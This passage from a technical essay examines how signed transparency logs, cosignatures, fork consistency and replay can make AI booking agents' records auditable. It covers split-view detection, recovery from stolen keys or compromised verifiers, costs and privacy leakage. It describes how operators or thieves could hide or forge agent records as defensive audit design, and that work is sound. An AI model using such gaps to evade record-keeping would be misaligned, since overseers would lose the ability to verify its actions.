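Step 5 also needs a program that always gives the same output for the same input, and a language model doesn't always do that. An auditor could treat the model's replies as recorded inputs and replay only the software around it. This would reveal whether the software changed a reply, but not whether the model made a bad choice. PeerReview has the same difficulty with any outside input. It can't detect, for example, that a weather station reported a light breeze as a gale. An action also counts as a fault only if it breaks a stated rule. If the agency's rules set only a price limit, buying a business-class ticket below that limit is not a fault.

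Replay works better for checking a verifier than an agent, because appraisal is normally deterministic. If the verifier signed its verdict together with hashes of the evidence, reference values and policy, an auditor who had those three inputs could rerun the appraisal and prove any error in the verdict.

| What the auditor has | Does it convince a third party? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Two signed tree heads for eight entries, with different roots | Yes | An honest log never signs both |
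| Signed tree heads for eight and 12 entries, and the 12 entries, whose first eight give a different root | Yes | No consistency proof can join the two, and anyone can check this |
| An operator that doesn't supply a consistency proof | No | The cause may be an outage |
| A log's receipt, and the complete entries of a later tree without the record | Yes, after any deadline for adding it | The log signed for something it doesn't hold |
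| A late entry, with no signed promise of a deadline | No | The sender or the network may have caused the delay |
| Two different instructions numbered 7, both signed by the agency | Yes, against the agency | Its numbering allows only one |
| Two verifiers that disagree | No | They may hold different reference values |
| A verdict that contradicts the inputs the verifier signed | Yes | Anyone can repeat the appraisal |

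Even a conclusive pair of tree heads proves only that a log's key signed conflicting views, not who was responsible or whether they did it on purpose. The Certificate Transparency project's timeline records that Izenpe, a Spanish certification authority, reused its log's live signing key for testing and inadvertently produced a split view. Izenpe lost its place as a log operator despite the innocent explanation. According to the IETF's SCITT standard, nobody can "frame" a log for records it didn't register, but this holds only while the operator keeps control of its keys.

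### When the auditors never communicate

Somebody has to hold both tree heads to prove a split view. In *Secure Untrusted Data Repository (SUNDR)*, Li, Krohn and colleagues (2004) worked out what is possible when nobody holds both. The paper describes a file system for people who don't trust the server that stores their files.

In the simplest version, users check that the history contains their own last operation, then sign the complete history together with their new operation. The server can still hide one user's change from another, but the two users then sign histories that can't be merged, so either will detect this on seeing any later operation by the other. Li and colleagues call this property fork consistency.

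Signing the whole history each time would be very slow, so the real system signs a summary of the files and a count of each user's operations. Suppose the user's agent and the airline both write to such a server, which hides the agent's third record from the airline:

```
The user's agent signs:   agent 3, airline 1
The airline signs:        agent 2, airline 2
```

If the server is honest, no count goes down from one signature to the next. Here, one of the counts goes down whichever signature came first, so anyone who sees both signatures knows that the server has split the history.

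Li and colleagues call fork consistency the strongest integrity possible without a trusted party online. It still allows an attack in which the user's agent registers "cheapest fare" and goes offline, and the server leaves that record out when the airline reads the log. The airline cannot notice the omission if it never hears from the user's side again.

Agent records could gain similar protection if every record contained the latest tree head its signer had seen. The log's operator would then expose the split by showing the airline any later record from the user's side. Emirdag's hash chain doesn't provide this protection because it links only one agent's records.

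The machine that writes every 5 seconds also comes from SUNDR. Anyone who sees its latest entry knows the server can have separated them from other readers for at most 5 seconds. Somebody has to trust the machine and keep it online, but its job is simple, and several copies can protect against one that fails.

### Recovering from a stolen log key

Suppose a log's operator discovers on day 30 that someone has copied its signing key, and can't tell when. The last tree head with enough independent cosignatures dates from day 12. The thief can sign a receipt with any date, so a receipt dated day 9 proves nothing by itself. The day-12 tree head is still reliable evidence because the thief doesn't have the witnesses' keys.

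| Record | Does it stand? | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| In the day-12 tree | Yes, as a record that existed by day 12 and hasn't changed since | A new inclusion proof that leads to the day-12 tree head |
| Has a receipt dated day 9 but isn't in the day-12 tree | No | An explanation, since either the thief forged the receipt or the log dropped the record |
| Registered on day 20 here and in another log | Yes, on the other log's receipt | That receipt |
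| Registered on day 20 only here, with a matching record from the airline | Its content does, if the two companies aren't colluding | The airline's signature, and an outside source for the date |
| A machine's evidence, registered on day 20 only here | Not yet | Re-appraisal, and proof from elsewhere of when the machine signed it |
| Registered on day 20 only here, with nothing else to support it | Only as something the agency signed at some time before day 30 | Bank records, messages or other traces |

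The day-12 tree head doesn't show that the log had registered everything it received. If the thief was already active on day 5, some records may be missing from the part of the log that is still considered valid.

Recovery could then go as follows:

1. The operator stops accepting records and saves a copy of every entry and tree head.
2. It asks customers, auditors and witnesses for the receipts and tree heads they hold. Any that conflict with its own copy show what the thief did.
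3. It opens a new log with a new key. The opening entries contain the day-12 tree head with its cosignatures, and a hash of everything from days 13 to 30, marked as unconfirmed.
4. Each company registers its records from those 18 days again, both in the new log and in one run by somebody else. It attaches the old receipt and any supporting records.
5. The operator publishes the cut-off, so that people who hold old receipts know which ones to doubt.

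The new receipts are dated day 31 or later, and nothing can restore the original dates. A booking agent that makes 20 records a day would have to register 360 again, which takes seconds. Finding the airline's copies would take much longer.

Step 3 keeps the doubtful entries because the SCITT standard allows a rollback that would let a dishonest operator discard them. The standard leaves revoking compromised keys out of scope. The IETF's *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Receipts*, which defines the receipt format, says some receipts should be revocable but doesn't specify how. An auditor who checks a forged receipt offline in December could therefore find it valid and never learn of the theft.

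After the break-in at its Log Server 2, DigiCert followed part of this procedure by telling certification authorities to get a promise from another trusted log for anything they had submitted after the cut-off (DigiCert, 2020). Its last good tree head was from only about two hours before the break-in. The example has 18 doubtful days because of the gap in witnessing, and hourly cosignatures up to day 30 would have reduced them to about an hour.

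### Recovering from a compromised verifier

A verifier's verdicts don't form a tree, so an auditor can't use a tree head to identify the last good one. Which verdicts the auditor has to recheck depends on what went wrong. Suppose the verifier's owner again discovers the problem on day 30.

| What happened | Verdicts in doubt | How to settle them |
|---|---|---|
| Someone stole the signing key | All, except those that a sound log registered before the earliest possible theft | Re-appraise the evidence |
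| Someone added a false reference value on day 12 | Approvals since day 12 that relied on that value | Compare the measurement with values from another source |
| Someone deleted a correct reference value on day 12 | Rejections since day 12 | Re-appraise with the correct value |
| The software accepted old evidence | Approvals of that type of evidence since the faulty version | Compare the signed nonce with the one for that session |

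The false reference value is the easiest case if the verifier registered its reference values in a log each time they changed. Without such a history, the auditor has only the owner's word for the day 12 date and has to treat every approval as doubtful.

For each doubtful verdict, the auditor or a different verifier reappraises the stored evidence. The new result should include a reference to the verdict it replaces, and the auditor should keep both, since someone may have acted on the old one, for example by refusing a refund. If each check took 5 milliseconds, as in the guardrail tests by Jin and colleagues, one computer could repeat 100,000 checks in about eight minutes. Collecting the evidence and reference values would take most of the time.

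If the agency kept only verdicts, a doubtful approval is unsupported but may still be correct, and the auditor has to rely on the airline's records instead. The auditor should also find out whether the verifier approved any log's hardware, because that log's receipts may then need checking too.

### What the checks cost

Sello's receipts take little computing time and little storage. Each receipt names its log in the part that the service signs, so recording a purchase in three logs requires three receipts. With Figuera's 467-byte receipt and a 640-byte inclusion proof, 100,000 purchases in three logs take up about 330 megabytes.

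Running a large public log costs far more. *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) reports that the annual cloud bill for Let's Encrypt's older logs was approaching seven figures. Each six-month section of a log held between 7 and 10 terabytes in a single database, and readers downloading everything could overload it. The newer design stores the log as fixed files of 256 items each, which are cheap to copy and serve. Agent logs would start much smaller, but an auditor looking for missing records would also have to download them in bulk.

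Certificate logs depend on sponsors and volunteers. Porada (2019) says in *How Let's Encrypt Runs CT Logs* that Sectigo and Amazon Web Services covered a significant part of the cost of Let's Encrypt's log. Sectigo is itself a certification authority, so it was helping to pay for a log that records its own certificates. According to *The Tuscolo Static CT log*, the operator of that log pays for it out of pocket, partly to show how cheap the newer design is. Valsorda still calls the list of independent operators "uncomfortably short". Certification authorities use these logs because browsers require them to, but nobody can yet require the same of booking agents.

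Somebody also has to do the checking. PeerReview gives that work to the participants, who check each other, and its cost depends on how certain they want to be. Let N be the number of companies, φ the fraction that are dishonest, and P the acceptable chance that some company has only dishonest checkers. Each company then needs

```
w = ln(1 − (1 − P)^(1/N)) / ln φ
```

checkers, rounded up. With 1,000 companies, a tenth of them dishonest, certainty requires 100 checkers for each company. Accepting a 0.1% chance of failure reduces that to six. The formula assumes that dishonest companies can't choose whom they check, so the booking agency must not pick its own checkers.

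How long logs are kept also matters. Haeberlen and colleagues recommend keeping them for months at least. Proof of a fault remains valid after the log is gone, but a company that is only under suspicion can stay silent until the others delete the entries they would need to investigate it.

### What the logs reveal

Kühlewind and Birkholz point out that a log entry containing only a hash still reveals that an interaction took place at a certain time. If a reader knows which agent belongs to a lawyer, a burst of entries at midnight may be informative on its own. A receipt can also reveal information, because it gives the size of the log. The IETF's receipt standard gives the example of a log that holds only data breach notices, where a receipt for one notice shows how many came before it.

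A plain hash may not hide the text. The agency's instruction has few likely wordings, so a reader can hash "cheapest fare", "business class" and a few hundred others and see which one matches. The agency can prevent this by adding a long random number to the text before hashing it, but it must keep that number for the auditor.

According to Kühlewind and Birkholz, the identifiers sent with each request can also reveal the rough size and structure of a job and who took part in it earlier. The airline could learn from them that the user's agent had asked four other companies first. Operators already use such data to profile accounts, and attackers use it to study their targets.

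Sending a record to more logs makes it harder to hide, because one uncompromised log is enough to keep it visible, but it also makes a leak more likely, because any compromised log can expose it. With three logs, each with an independent 5% chance of being compromised, the chance of losing the record from all of them is 1 in 8,000, while the chance that at least one leaks it is 14%. With five logs, the chance of a leak rises to 23%. To compare logs, an auditor needs the same hash in each, which also lets any other reader match the entries.

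The available remedies each take something away from an outsider who wants to check the records:

| Remedy | What it hides | What an outsider can no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| Detached payload: the log holds a hash and the text stays elsewhere | The conversation | Read the record, unless someone supplies the text |
| A different identifier for each service | That the same agent used the airline, a hotel and a clinic | Follow the job from one company to the next, or see that an agent's records are complete |
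| Encryption to named auditors | The content or the identifiers, from everyone else | Check anything that needs the encrypted part |
| Registering one hash for a whole batch of records | How many there were and exactly when | Learn of a problem before the batch is complete |

None of these remedies affects the checks on the log itself, so two auditors can still prove a split view without reading any conversations. But the auditors can no longer notice that a record is false, or that the agency's version of the instruction differs from the airline's.

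Encryption to named auditors also requires the parties to decide, when they encrypt a record, who may read it later. A court or consumer group that takes up the case afterwards has no key and must rely on someone who has one. Figuera warns that if the owner in Sello loses the decryption key, all past receipts become permanently unreadable. The booking agency could encrypt each record to both the user and one outside auditor, so that the audit could continue if one of them lost a key or the agency refused to cooperate. However, a thief could then read the records by stealing either key.
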